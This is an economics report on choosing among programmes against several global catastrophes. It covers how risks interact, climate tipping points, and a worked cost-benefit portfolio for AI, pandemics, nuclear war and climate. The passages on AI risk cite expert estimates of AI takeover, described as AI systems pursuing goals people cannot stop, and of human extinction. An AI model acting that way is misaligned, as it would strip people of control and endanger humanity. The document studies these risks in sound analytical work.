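Adding up pB gives the right total for the effects of one programme, but not for two programmes that would prevent some of the same events. Suppose a vaccine factory would stop half of all mega-viruses, and surveillance would catch a fifth of them, whether or not the factory would have stopped them. Together they would stop 60%, not 70%, because surveillance adds only a fifth of the half that the factory misses.

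With the factory in place, the benefit of surveillance falls from 0.062 to 0.043. That is still slightly above its cost, but the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.04, and the factory has raised the hurdle to 1.09. Society should therefore build the factory and skip the surveillance. If the two programmes averted entirely different pandemics, it should have both.

Two measures can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Detecting an outbreak early may achieve little without a vaccine, and a vaccine may arrive too late without early detection. An analyst should then estimate how much the two together would reduce the risk, since separate estimates would miss most of the benefit.

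### When a programme raises another risk

A programme that makes a catastrophe more frequent has a negative p for that risk. Martin and Pindyck state their result on partial reduction only for cuts between 0 and 100%, but the same algebra covers increases unless the added danger makes expected welfare infinitely bad. For the mega-virus, at η = 2, that would require an arrival rate more than six times as high.

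Suppose research on dangerous germs halves the risk of bioterrorism but, through laboratory accidents, makes mega-virus pandemics 5% more frequent. Its net benefit is 0.015, a gain of 0.024 from less bioterrorism minus a loss of 0.009 from more pandemics. The research would do net harm if it raised the frequency of pandemics by more than 13%. At that threshold, one extra pandemic about every 390 years would cancel out the benefit of preventing one bioterrorist attack every 50 years, because the average pandemic in the model does almost eight times as much harm as the average attack.

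Side effects can also make programmes complements when η is above 1. If the research costs 1.8% of consumption, society should reject it as a standalone programme, because the WTP is only 1.5%. But if society also averts all mega-viruses, including those that escape from laboratories, the research has no harmful side effect. Society would then pay 2.0% of its remaining consumption for the research, so it should go ahead. Averting mega-viruses raises the benefit of the research by more than it raises the hurdle.

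### When one catastrophe triggers another

Suppose a catastrophe multiplies hardship by m₁ on average, and has a chance q of immediately triggering a second one that multiplies it by m₂. If the sizes of the two are independent, the first catastrophe now multiplies hardship by

m₁[1 + q(m₂ − 1)]

on average. At η = 2, a climate catastrophe from the list of seven multiplies hardship by 4/3 and a mega-virus multiplies it by 5/4. If half of all climate catastrophes triggered a mega-virus, the first figure would rise from 4/3 to 3/2. The average loss of consumption would grow by a third, from 20% to 27%, but the increase in hardship would grow by a half, because the second disaster hits people who are already poorer.

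The WTP to avert a climate catastrophe would rise from 4.8% to 7.2%, well above the 4% cost. Whether society should then avert it depends on whether another programme could prevent the disaster it triggers. A programme that averts all mega-viruses would also stop the triggered ones, so the climate programme would prevent only the direct damage and would stay out of the best set. If the triggered disaster were equally harmful but no other programme could prevent it, the climate programme would join the best set. A 19% chance of triggering such a disaster would be enough.

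When one catastrophe can trigger another, the scaled benefits of averting each therefore no longer sum to the scaled benefit of averting both. If a climate catastrophe can trigger the mega-virus, the benefit is 0.220 for averting the virus and 0.078 for averting the climate catastrophe. The benefit of averting both is 0.272, less than the sum of 0.298, because the separate figures both include the pandemics that climate catastrophes would trigger, and society can prevent those only once.

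A programme may also create a new way for one disaster to set off another. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but only while the spraying continued. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, consider what would happen if a pandemic, a nuclear war or another disaster stopped the spraying. Temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, while people were still struggling with the first disaster.

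According to a summary of the paper from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, society should spray only if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than this double disaster is. Suppose the chance from climate change alone is 5%. If there is a 10% chance that something halts the spraying, and a 30% chance that the sudden warming then causes a global catastrophe, spraying replaces a 5% risk with a 3% risk. If the chance of a halt is 20%, the new risk is 6% and society is better off without spraying. Preventing pandemics and wars could therefore make spraying a good idea when it would otherwise be a bad one. This rule assumes that the only goal is to minimise the risk of global catastrophe, so it leaves out ordinary costs and benefits.

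Baum argues for studying catastrophes together in general in the Scientific American article *When Global Catastrophes Collide*. To judge climate engineering, an analyst has to know how likely other catastrophes are, whether society could keep the engineering going through them, and how well society could endure the rapid warming if the engineering stopped. The last two are uncertain. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a debate over how serious and how manageable a sudden halt would be, and notes that the resulting warming might trigger abrupt climate changes.

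### How much do climate tipping points interact?

Economists have measured links between catastrophes most carefully for climate tipping points, abrupt and irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, added five of them to the DICE model. They used a survey of experts to set how likely each one is and how much it changes the chance of the others. Adding the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, from $15 to $116.

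The links between tipping points explain little of that increase. Without them, the figure would have been $109. Even with pessimistic assumptions about the links, it reached only $121.

The average obscures large changes in the cost of carbon along particular paths. If the Greenland ice sheet collapses, the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards become more likely to fail, and the cost of carbon jumps because cutting emissions might still save them. If the currents then fail, the cost drops sharply because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that damage. A planner who sets a budget once, using averages, would not increase spending when doing so would do the most good.

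*Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, an early draft by Lemoine and Traeger (2014), modelled three tipping points: one makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide, one halves the rate at which nature removes the gas, and one makes damage rise faster with warming. Together they raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 a tonne. This increase was 5% larger than the sum of the increases from each tipping point alone, and for 2050 it was 30% larger.

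Lemoine and Traeger explain that even this modest excess is informative because a tax that helps avoid one tipping point also helps avoid the others. Without links between the tipping points, the combined effect should therefore be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The links more than offset this overlap. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), again found that tipping points nearly double the tax, and that they raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by almost 150%.

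Most of the gap between an eightfold increase and a doubling comes from the welfare formula rather than from disagreement about tipping points. With DICE's usual preferences, Cai and colleagues also get roughly a doubling, from $15 to $28. Their main results use a formula that separates dislike of risk from dislike of unequal consumption over time, two attitudes that η combines. They emphasise high risk aversion, but their own tests suggest that the attitude to unequal consumption matters more. With low risk aversion, making people more willing to accept unequal consumption over time raises the figure to $104, and then raising risk aversion to about 3 adds only $12.

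Cai and colleagues assume that each tipping point eventually reduces world GDP by 5 to 15%, and call these damage figures the most debatable part of their model. Tipping points may also be less closely linked than a row of dominoes. The Ecologist's *Cascading climate tipping points 'likely'* reports a later finding that tipping in the Amazon and in frozen Arctic soils need not trigger other tipping points.

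Cutting emissions affects every tipping point, so an analyst choosing among programmes can usually treat the tipping points as one climate catastrophe. If the links between them raised the benefit of averting that catastrophe by 6%, as they did the cost of carbon, the ratio B/K at η = 2 would rise from 1.21 to about 1.3, still below the hurdle of 1.45.

### AI, disease, nuclear war and climate

There is much less evidence on links between different kinds of catastrophe, and little of it is quantitative. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often study pandemics, nuclear war and AI in isolation, although all of them arise within one connected global system.

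*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, assesses six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It discusses interactions among the risks and influences common to all six, including new technology and weak or uncoordinated governance. Because governance is a common cause, improving it might lower several risks at once, even if none of the catastrophes could trigger another.

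AI both raises and lowers biological risk. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses and calls for layers of defence before such abilities become more advanced. *It's not just misuse* (Atlantic Council, 2026) also warns of accidents, because accidental releases are already a serious weakness and AI is expanding what biologists can do. *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that AI is cutting the time needed to track pathogens from weeks to hours. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's protective uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

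None of these assessments estimates the net effect, so an analyst can't yet say whether AI's p for pandemics is positive or negative. If AI made mega-viruses and bioterrorist attacks 20% more frequent, society would pay 4.8% of consumption, at η = 2, to prevent that increase alone, as much as it would pay to avert the climate catastrophe. This figure excludes every other danger from AI. But much of the value of preventing the increase would disappear if society averted pandemics in some other way.

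ALLFED's *Systemic cascading and compound risks* describes how AI could contribute to nuclear war by heightening tensions, speeding up arms races and making miscalculation more likely. According to a list compiled by the World Academy of Art and Science, the Global Challenges Foundation's December 2025 report names AI in military decision-making as a separate catastrophic risk. An analyst who gives that risk its own row should not also count the resulting wars under nuclear war.

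The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risk 2024* (2024) warns that climate change threatens the safety of nuclear facilities through rising seas and extreme weather. But damage to a power station is a much smaller disaster than a nuclear war, so we can infer little from this threat about whether nuclear war is more likely in a warmer world.

### Resilience as shared protection

Some measures protect against many catastrophes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks, with alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available.

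Kapoor and Narayanan give a fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of circulation relies on a single barrier and would delay its spread by a few months at most. Checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials would help against a biological attack whether or not the attackers had used AI.

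Those two measures make attacks rarer, while other kinds of resilience, such as stored food or backup power, make disasters milder. The next table shows what society would pay for a small improvement of either kind across all seven of Martin and Pindyck's threats, if it did nothing else.

| Improvement | WTP if η = 2 | WTP if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of catastrophe becomes 10% rarer | 4.9% | 11.5% |
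| Every type becomes 10% milder on average | 6.0% | 20.3% |

At η = 2, making all seven threats 10% rarer is worth slightly more than eliminating bioterrorism. An agency responsible for only one threat would see little of this benefit, because even for the mega-virus, the most harmful of the seven, a 10% cut in frequency is worth only 1.9% of consumption.

Resilience is worth much less to a society that has already dealt with most threats individually. If society averted the five catastrophes in the best set at η = 2, making the other two 10% rarer would be worth 0.4% of its remaining consumption. If the programmes against those five each removed only half of their threat, making everything that remained 10% rarer would be worth 2.3%. The case for resilience therefore depends heavily on how much of each threat the specific programmes leave in place, and on how many threats the list omits.

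Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the US government does badly. The executive branch, by contrast, can restrict AI companies on its own. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

Measures that help people recover from a catastrophe are useless if it kills everyone. Someone who mainly fears that AI will cause human extinction should therefore value stored food and backup power mostly for the chance that they stop a smaller disaster from leading to that extinction.

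## A portfolio of AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Martin and Pindyck left nuclear war off their list of seven threats and did not consider AI. The worked example here, which is new and not a published result, applies their method to both, alongside pandemics and climate change. Forecasters and researchers have estimated how likely these catastrophes are, but have said much less about how bad they would be or what it would cost to prevent them, so many of the inputs are assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, risk aversion (η) is 2, and growth and discounting are both 2% a year.

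### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Estimates differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they are about different events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the 10% case, half of the risk comes before 2050.

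An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They gave a 0.12% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group, all specialists, gave 20%.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger considers current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All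 Humans’*.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that an AI takeover in the next twelve months is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his estimate as near 50% over three years if the labs take no proactive steps.

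An AI takeover is not the same as extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people can't stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

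| Who | Event | Chance | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0016% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Evan Hubinger | Everyone dies within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
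| Paul Christiano | Takeover within a year | About 10% | About 10% |

It is hard to know whom to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting events like these. Hubinger and Christiano know the technology far better, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose careers in AI safety. The security experts Hall (2026) consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents so far call for tighter oversight, not panic. The example therefore uses a low, a middle and a high estimate.

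### The other three risks

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, in which 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%.

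The threshold of ten million deaths is only about 0.1% of humanity, so the average toll could be much higher. In an earlier tournament, twelve specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year. If the two groups' estimates are comparable, over 40% of nuclear catastrophes would be that deadly, and the average toll would be at least 4% of humanity. The superforecasters' answers are less consistent, because they gave about 0.05% a year in both surveys even though the minimum death toll was some eighty times higher in one than in the other.

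The example uses the experts' figure of 0.25% a year and assumes that an average nuclear war kills 5% of humanity and cuts the survivors' consumption by 10%. Famine after a large war could make the death toll far higher.

The example keeps Martin and Pindyck's assumption of one pandemic every fifty years, or 2% a year, killing 3.5% of people. That rate may be too high. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that the yearly chance of one as deadly as the 1918 influenza had ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%. The climate figures also come from the 2015 list, which gives a pessimistic arrival rate of 0.4% a year and an average loss of 20% of consumption.

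The AI estimates have to be split between extinction and catastrophes that leave survivors. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. If the ratio is similar for AI, about one in three AI catastrophes would end humanity. The expert panel's estimate of 0.14% a year under rapid progress then becomes roughly 0.1% for catastrophes with survivors and 0.05% for extinction. The example assumes that a catastrophe with survivors kills 20% of people and cuts everyone else's consumption by 20%.

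Deaths are easy to convert to lost consumption when η is 2 and a statistical life is worth seven times lifetime consumption. Killing a share φ of people then raises hardship, the average of 1/C, by a fraction 7φ. A nuclear war that kills 5% of people therefore multiplies hardship by 1.35, and the 10% fall in consumption raises that multiple to 1.35/0.9, or 1.5. Multiplying the increase of 0.5 by the war's arrival rate gives *a*.

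| Threat | Arrivals per year | Increase in hardship | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 25% | 0.0050 |
| AI catastrophe with survivors | 0.1% | 200% | 0.0020 |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 33% | 0.0013 |
| Nuclear war | 0.25% | 50% | 0.0013 |

Pandemics contribute more than half of the total, because they are so much more frequent than the others.

### Four expensive programmes

Suppose that society is considering four large programmes:

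- The pandemic programme is the one from the 2015 list, with systems to find infected travellers and a large vaccine factory. It costs 2% of consumption and removes the threat.
- The nuclear programme shrinks arsenals and pays for conventional forces to replace them. It costs 1.5% and halves the risk. Both figures are assumptions.
- The AI programme costs 3% and halves the risk. One percentage point pays for safety work, and the other two are consumption that people forgo because AI develops more slowly. These figures are assumptions too.
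- The climate programme holds greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. As in 2015, it costs 4% and removes the threat.

The first calculation leaves out extinction. The four *a*'s total 0.0096, so the denominator R − Σa is 0.0304.

| Programme | WTP | Cost | B | K | B/K | Highest possible hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 14.1% | 2% | 0.164 | 0.020 | 8.05 | 1.10 |
| Nuclear | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.021 | 0.015 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
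| AI | 3.2% | 3% | 0.033 | 0.031 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Climate | 4.2% | 4% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

All four programmes pass the test when assessed separately. The pandemic and nuclear programmes clear even their highest possible hurdles, so both belong in the best set. Carrying out both raises the hurdle for the AI and climate programmes to at least 1.18, which neither reaches. Carrying out all four would therefore be worse than carrying out only the pandemic and nuclear programmes, by about 0.9% of consumption.

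Lowering the arrival rate of AI catastrophes with survivors to 0.02%, in line with the panel's slow scenario, doesn't change the best set. AI would then fail even the separate test, and climate would narrowly fail it.

The climate result depends on figures that are more than a decade old, and newer ones could strengthen or weaken the case for the climate programme. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would reduce world GDP in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7%. At a cost of 2%, the programme would easily qualify. But if the chance of a climate catastrophe by 2100 is only 10%, or about 0.14% a year, the programme fails the separate test even at that lower cost.

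### Adding extinction

Extinction needs the constant L for the value of being alive, again set at 8. If r is the yearly risk of extinction, total welfare is

V = 8/(0.02 + r) − [product of (1 + K)] / (0.04 − Σa + r)

The sum Σa runs over the dangers that remain, and the product runs over the programmes society carries out. The first term is the value of being alive, which only r affects, and the second is the hardship of those who live. The AI programme halves both r and the danger from AI catastrophes that leave survivors.

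The low case uses the sceptics' figure for r, 0.0016% a year, and the panel's slow scenario for catastrophes with survivors. The middle case uses 0.05%. The high case uses Hubinger's 1% but leaves the other AI danger at its middle value, because he was writing about extinction. In all three cases, AI is for now the only possible cause of extinction.

| Programmes carried out | Low | Middle | High |
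|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368.46 | 357.90 | 241.92 |
| Pandemic | 372.13 | 361.83 | 244.20 |
| Pandemic and nuclear | 372.17 | 361.89 | 244.17 |
| Pandemic and AI | 371.58 | 366.37 | 294.60 |
| Pandemic, nuclear and AI | 371.62 | 366.42 | 294.60 |
| All four | 371.45 | 366.26 | 294.35 |

In the low case, society should carry out the pandemic and nuclear programmes, as before. In the middle case, it should add the AI programme. In the high case, it should drop the nuclear programme, because humanity would probably not last long enough to benefit much from it. The AI decision matters enormously, while the nuclear decision in the high case makes a difference too small to appear in the table.

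After carrying out the pandemic and nuclear programmes, society would be willing to give up about 1.1% of its remaining consumption to halve the danger from AI in the low case, 16% in the middle case and two-thirds in the high case. With AI's other dangers at their low value, the AI programme, which costs 3% of consumption, becomes worthwhile once the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 reaches about half a percent. Almost everyone in the debate except the sceptics puts the chance above that. For most people, then, the harder question is whether spending 3% of consumption would halve the danger.

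Small extinction risks can also change the decision about climate. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. If his figures for the first three are treated as chances of extinction, and the AI danger stays at its middle value, society should carry out all four programmes. The climate programme is worth including by a margin of less than 0.1% of consumption, and only because of an extinction risk of one in 100,000 a year, which is too small for anyone to measure.

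Constant yearly rates suit pandemics better than AI, since Hubinger and Christiano both think much of the danger from AI lies in the next few years. A permanent tax poorly describes the response to a temporary danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), instead considers a single risk at the end of a period of about ten years, during which society can spend money to lower it. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it.

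Jones finds that the best policy in his baseline case, which gives no weight to future generations, is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger passes. Because American regulators value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his model, however, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes only about 3% of the risk, and spending 15.8% removes a third.

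The spending Jones recommends falls quickly as the risk shrinks. At a risk of 0.5%, the best spending is 8.3% of GDP, and below about 0.24% his formulas imply that society should spend nothing. The sceptics' estimate is about 0.016% per decade, far below that cut-off. Jones says that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, and that the exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. But he draws his risks from a range of 0 to 2%, so most of his cases assume a risk well above the sceptics' estimate.

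Jones considers only AI. He notes that other extinction risks could enter through the discount factor, and would make little difference if they are small. That is true of the benefit of reducing AI risk, but his calculation doesn't account for a society that also gives up several percent of consumption to address climate change and pandemics, and so has less left to spend on AI.

### What slowing AI would cost

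Martin and Pindyck extend their method to bonanzas, events that raise consumption. Projects such as blue-sky research make bonanzas more likely. The same rules apply, because a bonanza speeds up the decline of hardship just as averting a catastrophe does. If a breakthrough raises consumption by 25%, it lowers 1/C by 20%. One such breakthrough every forty years is worth 0.2 × 0.025, or 0.005, the same as removing the threat of pandemics.

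Stopping AI permanently would avert the catastrophes it might cause, but would also forfeit its breakthroughs. In the middle case, AI catastrophes with survivors contribute 0.002 to the danger, which a 25% breakthrough once a century would offset. If AI would bring breakthroughs of that size more often, stopping it would do more harm than good, unless AI might also cause extinction.

The extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on η. Jones (2024) considered a case in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With the assumptions used here and no other threats, total welfare is 375 if growth stays at 2% and 391.7 if it rises to 10%, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.3%. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 6.25%, because extra consumption soon loses its value when η is 2. If η is 1 and a year of life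 today is still worth seven times consumption, society should accept a risk of up to a third for 10% growth. Jones found that larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

A pause sacrifices much less than a permanent stop. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He reasons that if the labs later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Better security and a later slowdown are therefore complements, because each achieves more with the other.

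Suppose that a pause delays the jump from 2% to 10% growth by a year. Consumption is then about 8% lower at every later date than it would have been without the pause. This loss matters less than its size suggests, because it falls on people who are rapidly becoming very rich. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.17 percentage points when η is 2, or about 0.7 points when η is 1.

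If one takeover in ten led to extinction, Christiano's 10% would mean a 1% chance of extinction. The pause would then have to remove a sixth of that danger if η is 2, or two-thirds if η is 1. His proposal covers only algorithms, so people could keep using existing AI and the loss would probably be smaller than in this calculation.

Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths. Around 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would soon prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would mean that almost 0.2% of people die who would otherwise have lived. Counting those deaths could roughly double the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a pause at η = 2, though the increase would be smaller if most of the people saved would be old.

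Expecting a boom also changes the value of the other programmes. If growth rises to 10%, R rises from 0.04 to 0.12, and the WTP to avert pandemics falls from 14.1% to 4.3%. The WTP to avert a climate catastrophe falls from 4.2% to 1.2%, well below the 4% cost of averting it. Someone confident that AI will make everyone rich should be less willing to pay for climate policy now and more willing to pay to prevent extinction.

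### Cheap programmes

Most real proposals cost far less than any of these four. Williams and colleagues asked experts about a secure network that would let leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that $500 million would raise the chance of its being set up from 15% to 25%. Spending the $500 million would therefore reduce the risk by an expected 2.5%.

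Even if society had to spend $500 million every year forever, the cost would be about 0.0005% of world output, and B/K would be around 200. The superforecasters were less hopeful about the network and thought nuclear war less likely, but their figures still give a ratio of about 20. The other favourite in the survey was for each nuclear power to review how its weapons might go off by accident, and the superforecasters' figures give that a ratio of about 5. These calculations leave out the cost of building and running the network or carrying out the reviews. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which describes the same research, reports that experts considered better-known ideas, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, less important.

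In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needs to spend about $31 billion a year, or 0.03% of its output, on preparing for pandemics. That spending would have to prevent only about one pandemic in 400 to clear a hurdle of 1.3.

The next table uses the same hurdle to show the smallest cut in each risk that would justify a programme costing 0.01% of consumption, or roughly $10 billion a year.

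| Risk | Smallest worthwhile cut |
|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.08% |
| Nuclear war | 0.3% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.3% |
| AI, low case | 0.6% |

A competent programme of that size should achieve these cuts, so society can carry out all four. Even someone who accepts the sceptics' view of extinction from AI should support a cheap safety programme that works at all. Society would have to choose if the programmes cost several percent of consumption, as a large slowdown in AI, a rapid end to carbon emissions or the replacement of nuclear arsenals might.

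### Who pays for what

Actual spending doesn't follow the danger figures in this example. Climate receives by far the most. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023, nearly 2% of world output. Much of this is investment in things like power stations and electric cars, and people would have spent part of that money anyway, so they give up much less than $1.9 trillion of consumption.

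The World Health Organization and the World Bank found that international funding for pandemics was about $10.5 billion a year less than needed. In the area of nuclear weapons, most of the money goes into the arsenals themselves. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put that spending at about $100 billion in 2024, 200 times the sum in the survey's funding question.

Spending on AI safety is harder to count, because much of the work takes place inside companies that mostly don't report it separately. Jones thinks society very likely spends too little on it. In most cases, he thinks it would be worthwhile to spend 1% of American GDP, or almost $300 billion a year. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of people. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

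Some governments assess these risks side by side. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register places dozens of threats, including pandemics, on one chart of likelihood and impact. A 2022 American law required the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks, and this led to the RAND study of six threats. The register and the study mainly compare the dangers, without identifying which combination of programmes to fund given what each costs and how much the others would achieve.

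Large private funders also tend to divide their work by cause. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the nuclear survey and is now called Coefficient Giving, runs separate programmes for AI and biosecurity. This division does little harm as long as each programme costs a tiny share of world output.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should let standard cost-benefit analysis guide their policy on catastrophes, and that this would already justify spending much more. The cheap programmes here support their argument. But in the first calculation, a government that tested each of the expensive programmes separately would approve all four, when it should carry out only two.

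## Testing the answer, and when separate tests are good enough

The best set of programmes depends on inputs that nobody knows well, so a planner needs to find out which of them could change the answer. Martin and Pindyck suggest repeating the calculation over a range of values. For their seven catastrophes, they map how the best set changes with risk aversion (η) and the rate at which society discounts future welfare (δ). Society should avert all seven only if both are low.

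The next table gives some points on that map, recalculated from their formulas with growth at 2%.

| η | δ = 1% | δ = 2% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All seven | All seven | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms |
| 2 | All seven | All except climate and earthquakes | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms |
| 3 | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods |
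| 4 | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism |

The mega-virus belongs in the best set everywhere on the map, which extends to a δ of 8%, while climate belongs in it only for some values of η and δ. A planner can therefore recommend the pandemic programme without settling the argument over η and δ, but cannot do the same for the climate programme.

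The assumed costs should be tested too. With η and δ at their usual values of 2 and 2%, and the rest of the best set held fixed, the mega-virus programme would be worth carrying out at any cost up to 13% of consumption. Martin and Pindyck assume it costs 2%. The bioterrorism programme would be worth carrying out only at a cost up to 3.4%, and they assume 3%. That 3% is a guess, so bioterrorism may not belong in the best set.

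### Who decides η and δ?

Martin and Pindyck treat both numbers as policy choices with no single correct value. Research in macroeconomics and finance suggests a δ of 2 to 5%, but some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue on ethical grounds that it should be zero. Measurement alone can't settle η either, because η also reflects how much society minds inequality between generations, which is an ethical question.

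Governments already make this choice indirectly. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, report that the White House office that reviews American regulations tells agencies to discount future costs and benefits at 3% and 7% a year. These are rates for money, not welfare. The usual formula for converting between them, which ignores catastrophes, is δ + ηg, where g is growth. A rate of 7% then implies a δ of 5% if η is 1 and 3% if η is 2. In both cases society should avert only the mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms. A rate of 3% implies a δ of 1% if η is 1, and society should avert all seven. (If η is 2, a rate of 3% would require a negative δ.)

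A government should use the same values for every programme. If the health ministry used a δ of 5% and the environment ministry used 1%, their results would differ even for identical threats.

### When small changes have huge effects

At η = 4, a small change in one threat can greatly change the WTP to avert each of the others. If the average climate catastrophe destroyed 22% of consumption instead of 20% (a β of 3.5 instead of 4), the climate threat would add 0.024 to Σa instead of 0.012, and the denominator R − Σa would fall from 0.0148 to 0.0028. The WTP to avert the mega-virus would rise from 31% to 56%, although the virus would be no more dangerous. At an average climate loss of about 22.5%, expected welfare would be minus infinity. The published estimates behind the 20% figure range from 10% to 30%.

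Most of this increase comes from outcomes far too rare to have been observed. Suppose β is 3.5 but no single climate catastrophe can reduce consumption below some minimum share of its previous level.

| Minimum share left | Chance that a climate catastrophe would otherwise leave less | WTP to avert the mega-virus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 | 36% |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 47% |
| No minimum | – | 56% |

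The last nine percentage points come entirely from catastrophes that destroy more than 99% of consumption.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues more generally that people have too little evidence to know how bad the worst cases could be, and that averaging over this uncertainty makes extreme losses more likely than a single best estimate would suggest. He argues that this effect can easily outweigh discounting. In Martin and Pindyck's model with η at 4, an analyst who assigns even a 1% chance to β being 3 or less gets an expected welfare of minus infinity, however mild the other possibilities are.

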